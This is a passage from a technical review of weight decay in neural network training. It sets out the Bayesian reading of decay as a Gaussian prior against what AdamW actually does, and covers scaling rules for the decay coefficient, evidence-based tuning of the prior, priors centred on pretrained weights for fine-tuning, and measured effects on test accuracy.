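With K-FAC, weight decay could produce large gains even without normalisation. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of an unnormalised VGG network from 83.9% to 89.8% under K-FAC, but only from 83.2% to 84.9% under minibatch gradient descent. An improvement from weight decay is therefore weak evidence about the prior unless the optimiser is known.

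### Rotational equilibrium

Gradient updates lengthen the weights and weight decay shortens them. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the analysis of this balance to individual units and other optimisers. They call the steady state rotational equilibrium, because each unit's weight vector turns by a constant average angle per step while its length stays about the same. Their derivation treats training as a random walk in which minibatch noise dominates the gradient. This is a drastic simplification, but the predicted angles closely matched those measured in the scale-invariant layers of a 50-layer image network and a modified GPT-2 language model.

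To test whether the turning itself accounts for the benefit of decay, they built optimisers that hold the length of each weight vector fixed and turn it by the equilibrium angle. They compared these with AdamW, keeping its settings except where the table notes tuning:

| Task | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, set angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3%; 72.5% after tuning |
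| GPT-2 loss on web text | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| German–English translation score | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0; 34.7 after tuning |

Controlling the angle was enough to match ordinary weight decay on all four tasks, after light tuning on two of them. In the translation task, the original decay was too weak for training to reach equilibrium, so imposing the equilibrium angle from the start made the weights turn far too slowly. The formula describes only the equilibrium, and training may stop well short of it if the run is short or λ is small.

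A longer GPT-2 run without decay became unstable, as D'Angelo and colleagues had observed in language model training. Kosson and colleagues found that their optimisers needed less warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually. They suggest that warm-up helps partly because weights that start shorter than their equilibrium length change direction too fast at first.

### Weights that the argument does not cover

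Scale invariance applies to weights immediately before a normalisation layer. The output layer normally has no normalisation after it, so a Gaussian prior on its weights can still limit a classifier's confidence. The finding that weight decay on the last layer barely matters was about accuracy, not confidence.

Doubling a ReLU unit's gain and shift doubles its output, but the next normalisation layer may cancel this. Van Laarhoven therefore argued that weight decay has a regularising effect only on the gains of the last normalised layer. This is true for a simple stack of layers, but in a residual network, skip connections can carry a unit's output past later normalisation, so its gain affects the final result.

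Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, tested whether this difference in structure matters. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, decay on gains and shifts raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network by 0.91 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3, which has no skip connections, by 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a residual network gained 0.3 points on average over ten runs. These results fit the explanation, though the Inception difference is small and averaged over only three trials. Pulling the gains towards one worked as well as pulling them towards zero, so the benefit did not require a zero mean.

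The scale-invariance argument applies less well to transformers. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer, separately for each example. In models such as GPT-2, it is applied to the inputs of a block of weights rather than to each weighted sum the block produces, so most of the weights are not scale-invariant. Kosson and colleagues nevertheless found that GPT-2's weights often changed direction at close to the rate predicted for scale-invariant weights. For such weights, decay can both constrain the function and set the speed of learning, so changing λ alters both.

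### The L2 penalty under Adam

Adam is an adaptive optimiser, which gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε). The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, avoids division by zero. Since √v is roughly the typical size s of the weight's gradient, weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar size.

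If the loss contains an L2 penalty, the penalty's gradient λw is also divided by s. As long as λw is small compared with s, the penalty moves the weight by about −ηλw/s. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.001. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, the penalty shrinks the first by 0.000001 per step and the second by 0.0001, so the weight with the larger gradient shrinks a hundred times more slowly.

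Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed taking the decay out of the division. In the form that the software library PyTorch uses, their optimiser AdamW makes the update

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/(√v + ε)

where m and v now come only from the gradient of the unpenalised loss. Every weight shrinks by the same fraction. They proved that when an optimiser scales different weights differently, no choice of L2 coefficient makes the two methods take the same steps.

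In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10, even the best L2 penalty did not clearly improve Adam. Decoupled weight decay (AdamW) reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam, both on CIFAR-10 and on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. Kosson and colleagues found a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10, about half a percentage point. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the weight vectors in some layers rotated about 30 times faster than in others, while under AdamW they all rotated at similar rates. Making the rates equal under Adam with L2 roughly closed the gap, which suggests that AdamW's advantage comes from more even learning across layers and not from a better prior.

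Adam with an L2 penalty keeps the Gaussian prior. If it converges, the average gradient of the penalised loss must be zero at that point, as it must be at a MAP estimate. Dividing by √v changes only the path and speed of optimisation. Loshchilov and Hutter obtained better networks with decoupled weight decay, which drops this condition.

### Where decoupled decay comes to rest

Suppose that AdamW uses the exact gradient and settles at fixed weights. The running averages then equal the gradient and its square, so the update is zero when

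(∂L/∂wᵢ) / (|∂L/∂wᵢ| + ε) = −λwᵢ

The corresponding condition for the Gaussian MAP estimate is ∂L/∂wᵢ = −λwᵢ. AdamW's condition instead divides the gradient by its own size, so as ε goes to zero, its left-hand side becomes +1 or −1 wherever the gradient is not zero. Each weight must then either have zero gradient or lie at one of the limits ±1/λ.

These are the conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW with exact gradients converges, it converges to a point that satisfies them. The result requires that the learning rate never increases, that its sum over all steps is infinite, and that v averages over at least as long a period as m. If the loss is convex, the point minimises the loss within these limits.

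A single weight w with loss ½(y − w)² and λ = 0.2 illustrates the difference from a Gaussian prior. For y = 1, the L2 penalty gives w = 0.83, whereas AdamW gives w = 1, the maximum likelihood estimate. For y = 10, the L2 penalty gives w = 8.33, whereas AdamW stops at its limit of 1/λ = 5. In Bayesian terms, AdamW's limits correspond to a uniform prior between −1/λ and 1/λ. This prior stops weights from growing without bound on separable data, but it does not shrink weights inside the limits.

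Other optimisers with decoupled weight decay impose similar constraints. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) gives a similar fixed-point argument for a family that includes Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. For Muon, the constraint limits the largest singular value of each matrix.

In practice, minibatch noise stops √v from falling to zero even where the average gradient vanishes. If each weight's typical gradient size sᵢ stays roughly constant near the end of training, the resting condition becomes ∂L/∂wᵢ = −λsᵢwᵢ. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that, with fixed scaling factors sᵢ, decoupled decay is equivalent to the penalty

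(λ/2) Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ²

This has the form of a Gaussian prior, but each weight has its own variance, 1/(Nλsᵢ). With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.1, the prior standard deviation would be 0.045 for a weight with sᵢ = 0.1 and 0.45 for one with sᵢ = 0.001.

These variances are hard to regard as beliefs held before seeing the data, because they depend on the gradients, and therefore on the data and the current weights. They also depend on the minibatch size. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the gradient noise, so where noise dominates, it doubles every implied prior variance, even though the problem and the network are unchanged.

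AdamW may also never converge. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) points out that no general proof of convergence exists, and Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, show that none is possible for a version with infinitely small steps and gradients averaged over the noise. They construct a smooth, strictly convex loss with a single minimum, on which the weights keep moving for ever for every sufficiently small λ. The example needs two directions in which the loss has zero curvature at its minimum. They also prove, under further assumptions, that training converges for small enough λ when the points of zero gradient are isolated and each has at most one such direction.

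### A Bayesian account of AdamW

One reply is that the Gaussian belongs somewhere else. Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, starts from the fact that the best value of one weight depends on all the others, which keep changing during training. The optimiser is therefore tracking a moving target, w*. Aitchison models its movement as

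w*(t + 1) = (1 − η²/(2σ²)) w*(t) + noise with variance η²

If this process runs for long enough, the target's variance is about σ², so σ² acts as a prior variance.

The standard method for tracking such a target is a Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts how the target has moved by multiplying the current estimate by 1 − η²/(2σ²). It then corrects the prediction using the new gradient, multiplied by the remaining uncertainty about the target. When the gradients are highly informative, this uncertainty is approximately η divided by the typical gradient size, as in Adam. The weight decay is decoupled because it comes from the prediction step, where the gradient scaling does not affect it.

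Loshchilov and Hutter cite Aitchison's theory as a justification for their method, and it explains why the decay should stay outside the division. It explains less well how strong the decay should be. Aitchison replaces η²/(2σ²) with a freely chosen number before running any experiments. The experiments use η = 0.001 and σ² of about 0.001, for which the theory gives a decay of 0.0005 per step, but Aitchison used 0.00005. That would require a prior variance ten times larger than the one in the rest of the algorithm.

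A simplified form of Aitchison's algorithm becomes identical to AdamW only as σ² goes to infinity, but in that limit the theory's weight decay is zero. For finite σ², the match is approximate and is closest for weights with large gradients.

The prior variance also behaves differently from the one in MAP estimation. AdamW removes a fraction ηλ of each weight per step, and setting this equal to η²/(2σ²) gives σ² = η/(2λ). Kosson and colleagues predict the same value for the mean squared weight at equilibrium under AdamW, but they derive it from a random walk, without a prior. Each step adds about η² to the squared weight and decay removes 2ηλ times the squared weight, so the two balance at η/(2λ).

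For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the standard deviation σ is about 0.07. For N = 50,000 examples, the MAP formula τ² = 1/(Nλ) gives a τ of about 0.014. More importantly, σ² does not depend on N and is proportional to the learning rate η, which does not appear in the MAP formula. Most training runs lower the learning rate towards zero, which would also shrink the width of Aitchison's prior towards zero. Rules for scaling AdamW's decay therefore have to take into account the learning rate as well as λ.

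The filtering account therefore restores a Bayesian interpretation of the form of AdamW's update, in which a Gaussian describes how the target drifts from one step to the next. It does not make the final weights a MAP estimate under a fixed Gaussian prior.

### Decay and training stability

Weight decay can destabilise training when weights are scale-invariant. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) observed this in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, where they trained image networks for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Once a network fitted its training set almost perfectly, the gradients became very small and weight decay outweighed them. The weights shrank, which raised the effective learning rate, until a few very large steps took the network out of the low-loss region. The gradients then became large and made the weights grow again,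 and the cycle restarted.

The equilibrium derived earlier assumed a constant G, but G changes here. The penalised loss has no minimum at non-zero weights, so after the network has fitted the data, decay keeps pulling the weights towards the origin, where steps are largest. The cycles disappeared when Lobacheva and colleagues held the length of the weights fixed. They also observed the cycles in more ordinary training with momentum and data augmentation.

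Weight decay also affects stability in networks without scale invariance. Stability depends on the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so it overshoots by more each step if h exceeds 2/η. During full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then stays close to that value. The loss rises on some steps but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

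An L2 penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should level off at 2/η − λ, which is almost the same value. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, tested this on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. In both kinds of network they trained, stronger decay slowed the rise in sharpness. What happened next differed:

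| | Plain network, one hidden layer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Limit 2/η | 100 | 200 |
| Sharpness under strong decay | Levels off well below the limit | Reaches the limit |
| Main effect of decay at the edge | A lower resting level | Smaller oscillations |

With λ = 0.02, the plain network's sharpness settled near 80, although it should have levelled off at 99.98. Results were consistent across six random seeds. The effect did not appear when weight decay was below a certain strength.

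Saether and colleagues explain the lower level by the fact that decay always pulls the weights towards the origin. If the sharpness S falls in that direction, decay lowers it at a rate of λ(w·∇S), while the gradient of the loss pushes it up. The downward effect became the stronger one before sharpness reached 2/η in the plain network, but not in the convolutional network at any decay strength they tested. They do not know why the architectures differ, and the two networks also had different learning rates, so architecture may not be the whole explanation.

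The plain network was still at the edge of stability despite its lower sharpness. Its loss rose on many individual steps while falling overall, so a sharpness of 80 against a limit of 100 was not a safety margin. The experiments used small networks and full-batch gradient descent, and the theory does not yet extend to minibatches or Adam. With full-batch gradient descent, though, weight decay and the L2 penalty are identical. Even where the Gaussian prior correctly describes the objective, it affects training much more than the tiny change in curvature from the penalty would suggest.

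## Choosing the prior's variance and mean

Engineers nearly always use data to set the prior's variance, although in principle a prior is chosen before seeing the data. They either compare several values on held-out examples or estimate one from the training set. Under AdamW, the best amount of weight decay also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the run. The prior's mean is nearly always zero, which is hard to defend when training starts from useful pretrained weights.

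### Searching with a validation set

The most common method is to train the network once for each of several values of λ and keep the value with the best validation score. The score reflects the whole training procedure, so a value of λ can score best because it produces a good effective learning rate, even if it implies an implausible belief about the size of the weights. The choice also depends on which score the engineer uses. In the earlier problem with 5% flipped labels, every τ gave the same accuracy, so only the validation loss could distinguish them.

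Each candidate value requires a full training run. Testing eight values with three random seeds each takes 24 runs, and three candidate values for each of ten layers give 59,049 combinations. The search also needs validation examples that could have been used for training, and a small validation set gives noisy scores. For a network that is 90% accurate, accuracy measured on 5,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, although testing every network on the same images cancels some of this noise when comparing them.

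### MacKay's evidence framework

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, offers a way to choose τ from the training data alone. For a given τ, this average over the prior is

p(D | τ) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w | τ) dw

If τ is very small, nearly every network drawn from the prior gives almost the same output for all inputs, so the average likelihood is low. If τ is very large, most draws make extreme predictions that fit the data poorly. The evidence, which is this average likelihood, usually peaks between these extremes.

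The integral has no exact solution for a deep network. MacKay's method approximates it and improves τ step by step. The formulas are simpler with the prior precision α = 1/τ²:

1. Pick a starting α and train the network to its MAP weights ŵ.
2. Compute the second derivatives of −log p(D | w) at ŵ. Their matrix has eigenvalues hⱼ, which measure how sharply the data determine each direction. Near ŵ, the posterior is then roughly a Gaussian with variance 1/(hⱼ + α) along direction j.
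3. Integrate this Gaussian to get the approximate evidence.
4. Replace α with γ/‖ŵ‖², where γ = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + α) is the effective number of parameters.
5. Retrain with the new α, and repeat until it stops changing.

The third step gives

log p(D | α) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (α/2)‖ŵ‖² − ½ Σⱼ log(1 + hⱼ/α)

The first two terms are the MAP objective. In the last term, √(1 + hⱼ/α) is the width of the prior along direction j divided by the width of the posterior. If the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior along one direction, that direction lowers the log evidence by log 10, or about 2.3. A smaller α widens the prior and allows a closer fit, but it also spreads the prior's probability over more weight vectors that the data rule out, so the evidence is not highest at the α that fits the data best. MacKay describes this as an automatic Occam's razor in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011).

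The fourth step comes from setting the derivative with respect to α to zero, treating the curvatures hⱼ as fixed. In terms of the variance, the step is τ² = ‖ŵ‖²/γ, an ordinary variance estimate (a sum of squares divided by a count) except that the count leaves out the weights that the prior has held near zero. The iteration began as a heuristic, and Li, Mao and colleagues later justified it formally and related it to expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables.

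MacKay (1996), in *Hyperparameters*, gives an example with four widgets. Each has an unknown property drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian with unknown variance τ². Measuring each once, with noise variance 1, gives 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The average squared measurement is 9.04, and noise accounts for 1 of that, so τ² should be about 8.04 and the prior precision α = 1/τ² about 0.124. Starting from α = 1, repeated re-estimation gives 0.221, 0.135 and 0.126, then settles at 0.124. The MAP estimates are about ±2.8 and ±2.5.

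The effective number of parameters here is 3.6. MacKay shows that the uncertainty in log α is about √(2/γ), so four measurements determine α only to within a factor of about two. He says that even γ ≈ 3 is often sufficient, because predictions tend to change little over that range. With a very weak signal, the evidence may have no peak. If the average squared measurement had been below 1, the method would have set τ to zero and estimated every widget as zero.

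### Why joint maximisation collapses

It may seem simpler to treat τ as one more trainable number and maximise p(D | w) p(w | τ) over the weights and τ together. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this product is

log p(D | w) − P log τ − ‖w‖²/(2τ²)

where P is the number of weights. At w = 0 the last term vanishes, and the middle term grows without limit as τ goes to zero. The log-likelihood cannot prevent this because it is finite at w = 0. A ten-class classifier with zero weights gives every class a probability of 10%, so for 50,000 images its log-likelihood is about −115,000. Fitting every image perfectly could gain at most 115,000. With a million weights, each halving of τ gains about 693,000.

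Code that leaves out the term −P log τ has the opposite problem. Raising τ then always reduces the penalty, so training keeps raising τ until the prior has no effect and the result is maximum likelihood estimation.

Averaging over τ before maximising over the weights, as Buntine and Weigend suggested, does not solve the problem. With a flat prior on log τ, the averaged prior is proportional to 1/‖w‖^P, which is again infinite at w = 0. Any peak away from zero satisfies α = P/‖w‖², whereas the evidence framework uses α = γ/‖ŵ‖². The two values of α are close when the data determine nearly every weight, but they can differ greatly when P is much larger than γ.

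MacKay demonstrated the difference by adding four unmeasured widgets. They carry no information, so the estimates for the first four should not change. He limited τ to values between 0.1 and 10, which keeps the density finite.

| Method | α, four measured widgets | Estimate for the 3.2 reading | α, with four unmeasured widgets added | Estimate for the 3.2 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate over the weights, then maximise over τ | 0.124 | 2.8 | 0.124 | 2.8 |
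| Integrate over τ, then maximise over the weights | 0.145 | 2.8 | 79.2 | 0.040 |

The second method also understates the error in its final estimate, giving an error bar of only 0.11. Without limits on τ, the density is infinite at zero in both cases, though there is also a lower peak near the sensible answer. With six or more unmeasured widgets, that peak disappears, and any search for higher density ends at zero. An overparameterised network has many weights that, like the unmeasured widgets, are poorly determined.

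The collapse happens because maximising density ignores volume. MacKay compares two zero-centred Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions whose standard deviations differ by 1%. Nearly all of each Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell, and the radii of the two shells also differ by 1%, yet the narrower Gaussian has a peak density about 20,000 times higher. He advises integrating over as many variables as possible. There are far more weights than prior variances, so the weights should be integrated out first.

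### The evidence in deep networks

For a million weights, the matrix of second derivatives has a trillion entries. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) approximated this matrix using only first derivatives of the network's outputs, and kept either its diagonal or a compact approximation for each layer. They also avoided retraining. In their larger experiments, they paused training every five to ten epochs to take about 100 gradient steps on the evidence, with a separate α for each layer.

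On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy to 80.5%, from 77.4% with cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the validation set. A residual network's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.1%, and its average log-likelihood per test image rose from −1.06 to −0.60. Training took about twice as long as a single run, enough time for an ordinary search to try only two values of λ.

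These gains probably overstate the advantage over a careful search. The residual network baseline used settings from an earlier paper, and with data augmentation it reached the same accuracy, though its predicted probabilities were still worse. Immer and colleagues matched or beat the cross-validated methods on six of eight small regression problems. On the yacht data, one of the other two, the version with the fullest curvature matrix had an average test loss of 5.89, against 2.30 for cross-validated MAP. They left batch normalisation out of the residual networks because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior.

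Later work is divided. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports the criticism that the approximation covers only one of the posterior's many peaks, and cites evidence that it selects models poorly, but concludes that it is a reasonable approach. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) tuned the prior variance by marginal likelihood and on a validation set, and found that the choice made no significant difference to how well an attacker could identify training examples. Attack success is only an indirect test of prediction.

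Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, identify a more basic problem. Shifting scale between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but alters both ‖ŵ‖² and the curvature. For example, for a one-unit network, c·max(0, ax), whose positive inputs have a sum of squares 100 times the noise variance, their evidence-based formula gives α = 0.50 when a = c = 1, but α = 0.11 when a = 3 and c = ⅓. The method therefore assigns different priors and uncertainties to two networks that make identical predictions.

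At an exact minimum of the L2-penalised loss, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, so only the first version could occur. Many training runs don't reach such a minimum, especially with early stopping or AdamW. Pal and Rai therefore rescale every unit to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing weights before computing the evidence, and prove that the result doesn't depend on the original scaling.

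### AdamW as a moving average

The largest language models are too expensive to train even twice, so engineers tune settings on small models and extrapolate. For that, they need to know how the best decay changes with the size of the model, data set and batch. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, start by rewriting the AdamW update as

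w(t) = (1 − 1/T) w(t − 1) + (1/T) q(t), with T = 1/(ηλ)

Here q(t) is the Adam step direction, −m/(√v + ε), divided by λ. The weights are an exponential moving average of past values of q, and T sets how far back the average reaches. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, T is 10,000 steps. A step taken 10,000 steps ago counts 37% as much as the latest one, and one taken 30,000 steps ago counts 5%. Raising either η or λ makes old minibatches lose influence sooner and leaves more noise in the weights.

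The averaging description is imperfect because each gradient depends on the current weights, so the values being averaged are not independent inputs. For scale-invariant networks, though, Wang and Aitchison proved that doubling η and the starting weights while halving λ and ε leaves the network's outputs exactly unchanged at every step. The outputs depend on η and λ only through the product ηλ and the size of the first steps relative to the starting weights.

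They proposed keeping the averaging time constant when measured in epochs. This time is B/(ηλN) epochs for N examples and batches of size B, so λ should be proportional to 1/N when η and B are fixed. They trained a residual network and a vision transformer on 80,000 to 1.28 million small ImageNet images. The best λ fell sharply as the data set grew, while the best averaging time in epochs changed much less. A small GPT model trained on web text for about four epochs showed a similar pattern.

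MAP with a fixed prior also has λ proportional to 1/N, but setting 1/(Nτ²) equal to Wang and Aitchison's λ makes τ² equal to η/B times the averaging time in epochs. The implied prior variance therefore depends on the optimiser's settings, so the shared 1/N scaling does not make AdamW's decay equivalent to a fixed prior.

### Scaling with width, batch size and training length

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for reusing a narrow network's settings in a wider one. It lowers Adam's learning rate η in inverse proportion to width, so λ must rise in proportion to width to keep ηλ constant. Wang and Aitchison found that raising λ this way made the best settings far more stable across widths, both for residual networks and for GPT models 256 to 1,024 units wide.

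Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain why it works. The theory behind μP assumes that the same relative change in a layer's weights alters its outputs more in a wider network. When they trained LLaMA language models, this was true only briefly at the start, and for most of training equal relative changes had about equal effects at every width. Since the relative size of an update settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), the product ηλ should stay constant across widths. The linear rule for λ is not settled, and *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) instead looks for the decay that keeps the gain of each part of the network the same across widths.

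The rule for keeping ηλ constant also transferred well in *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026). In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), tuned decay did not significantly beat zero decay in runs of 2,000 steps on a billion tokens. Short runs may end before decay has much effect.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) measured how the best weight decay varies with batch size and training length in hundreds of language model runs. Such models are usually trained on their data only once, so the paper expresses the averaging time as a fraction of the whole run. For a model with 610 million parameters, the best fraction stayed the same for batch sizes from 63 to 2,016 sequences. With η fixed, λ should therefore grow in proportion to the batch size.

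*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) recommends scaling both η and λ with the square root of the batch size. Their product still grows in proportion to the batch size, so both rules average over the same number of tokens and do not conflict.

The best fraction fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. Training the same model on four times as much data halves the fraction, so the average covers twice as many tokens. This differs from Wang and Aitchison's constant averaging time, which they had tested mainly on repeated data. The fitted law also predicted good settings for runs with 1,000 times as much computation as some of those used to fit it.

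| Change, by a factor of k | Adjustment to AdamW's λ |
|---|---|
| Data set, over a fixed number of epochs | Divide by k |
| Width, with η divided by k | Multiply by k |
| Batch size, with η fixed | Multiply by k |
| Tokens per parameter, with model, η and batch fixed, in a single pass | Divide by √k |

Tuning λ mostly gave small gains. With the 610-million-parameter model and batches of 504 sequences, replacing the usual λ of 0.1 with the best value lowered the validation loss from 2.573 to 2.570. With batches of 8,064, tuning λ lowered the loss from 2.923 to 2.891. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes, so λ is usually the better setting to adjust. A poor λ raises the loss most when the batch size is far from its usual value.

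### The best decay before and after fine-tuning

All these rules aim for the lowest loss at the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller data sets for particular uses. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested whether the same λ is best for both stages. Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of decay and fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems.

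| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best pretraining value of λ for OLMo-2 fell by a factor of six between 20 and 140 tokens per parameter. The square-root law predicts a fall by a factor of about 2.6 if the other settings stay the same. The two results agree in direction, but too few values of λ were tested to confirm the exact rate.

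The two aims conflicted most clearly at 140 tokens per parameter. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 worsened the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 worsened the loss to 2.706, yet both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose λ by validation loss would have rejected them. But a λ of 10 badly damaged pretraining. Models with more decay also did better when Han and colleagues varied the learning rates and the fine-tuning settings, so the result does not seem to depend on one choice of learning rate.

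Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more weight decay led to better fine-tuning. It made it easier for a simple linear classifier to read the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activations. It also lowered the rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each word attends to others. A λ of 1.0 roughly halved that rank, while the usual 0.1 left it nearly full. This fits the theory for two multiplied matrices, but the experiments do not establish that lower rank causes better fine-tuning. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and only one model was trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models trained much longer, a lower pretraining loss may matter more.

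### Centring the prior on pretrained weights

Fine-tuning also makes zero an odd choice of mean. Before the new data arrive, the best guess for each weight is its pretrained value, w₀. A Gaussian prior centred there gives the penalty

(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

This method has the name L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". In linear regression, the estimate along a direction with eigenvalue s becomes

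a = (sâ + κa₀)/(s + κ)

which is an average of the least-squares estimate â and the pretrained value a₀. If the new data say nothing about a direction, so that s = 0, the weight keeps its pretrained value. A zero-centred prior would erase it.

Suppose that s = κ = σ = 1, the true weight for the new task is 2 and the pretrained weight is 1.8. The MAP estimate has a variance of 0.25 whether the prior is centred on zero or on the pretrained weight. Its squared bias is 1 with the prior centred on zero and 0.01 with the prior centred on 1.8. If the pretrained weight were −2, centring the prior on it would raise the squared bias to 4, so using the pretrained weight as the centre helps only when the old task resembles the new one.

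Centring the prior on pretrained weights w₀ also makes the penalty depend on the direction of the weights, which is all that affects the output when a normalisation layer follows. For a direction at an acute angle θ to w₀, rescaling the weights can reduce the penalty no further than (λ/2)‖w₀‖² sin²θ, which increases with θ.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine introduced L2-SP in 2018 and found that it gave higher accuracy than ordinary weight decay when they fine-tuned image networks. The difference depends on how much decay a run applies. With AdamW at η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, 5,000 steps of decay shrink a weight by only 0.5%, so a prior mean of zero does almost no harm, even though it is an odd choice for fine-tuning. At η = 0.001, the same number of steps would remove 39% of any weight that training on the new data didn't otherwise change. Gradient descent from w₀ also tends to stay near its starting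 point, which gives fine-tuning some of the benefit of L2-SP without a penalty term.

L2-SP pulls equally on every weight, although the old task depends on some far more than others. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own precision. It uses the same Gaussian approximation as the evidence framework: the approximate posterior after the first task serves as the prior for the second. The penalty is

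½ Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²

where Fᵢ estimates how sharply the first task's data determine weight i. Weights that mattered little remain free to change. In experiments on sequences of image tasks and video games, networks trained this way kept much more of their earlier skill than networks trained without the penalty.

Treating the weights separately is a strong simplification. Suppose that the first task depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would then do no harm, but the penalty would be (F₁ + F₂)/2, the same as for raising both by 1, which would change the sum by 2. The method can therefore block harmless changes and underestimate the damage from others.

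The evidence framework can also set the strength of the pull. Replacing ‖ŵ‖² with ‖ŵ − w₀‖² gives τ² = ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/γ, so the prior becomes narrower as the new solution gets closer to the old one. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) uses Laplace evidence in this way to set the strength of priors centred on non-zero anchor values. The centre does not have to contain learned knowledge. Han and colleagues mention a 2023 method that pulls the weights towards their initial values during training to preserve the network's ability to learn new tasks.

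## Measured effects on memorisation and test loss

At its usual strength, weight decay rarely stops a large network from memorising its training set, but it often improves test results a little. The benefit is largest when a network passes many times over scarce data. Small language models trained this way did best with 8 to 32 times the usual decay. It is still unclear how much of this benefit comes from the penalty itself rather than from its effect on training.

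### Image classifiers with and without decay

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. These included Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional, and plain networks with only fully connected layers. In some runs the team also cropped the training images at random, so the network saw a slightly different version of each image in every epoch.

| Network | Random crops | Test accuracy with decay | Test accuracy without decay |
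|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Yes | 89.05% | 89.31% |
| Inception | No | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | No | 83.00% | 82.00% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 81.22% | 79.66% |
| AlexNet | No | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | No | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | No | 50.39% | 50.51% |

Every network reached at least 99.8% accuracy on its training set, with or without weight decay. On the 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 86% has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so the small differences for the normalised Inception network could easily be due to chance. Random crops raised that network's test accuracy by three percentage points or more.

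With weight decay on, Inception and the plain networks still fitted a randomly labelled training set perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge. For AlexNet, the penalty may have outweighed the benefit of memorising the labels, or it may only have made a good solution harder to find.

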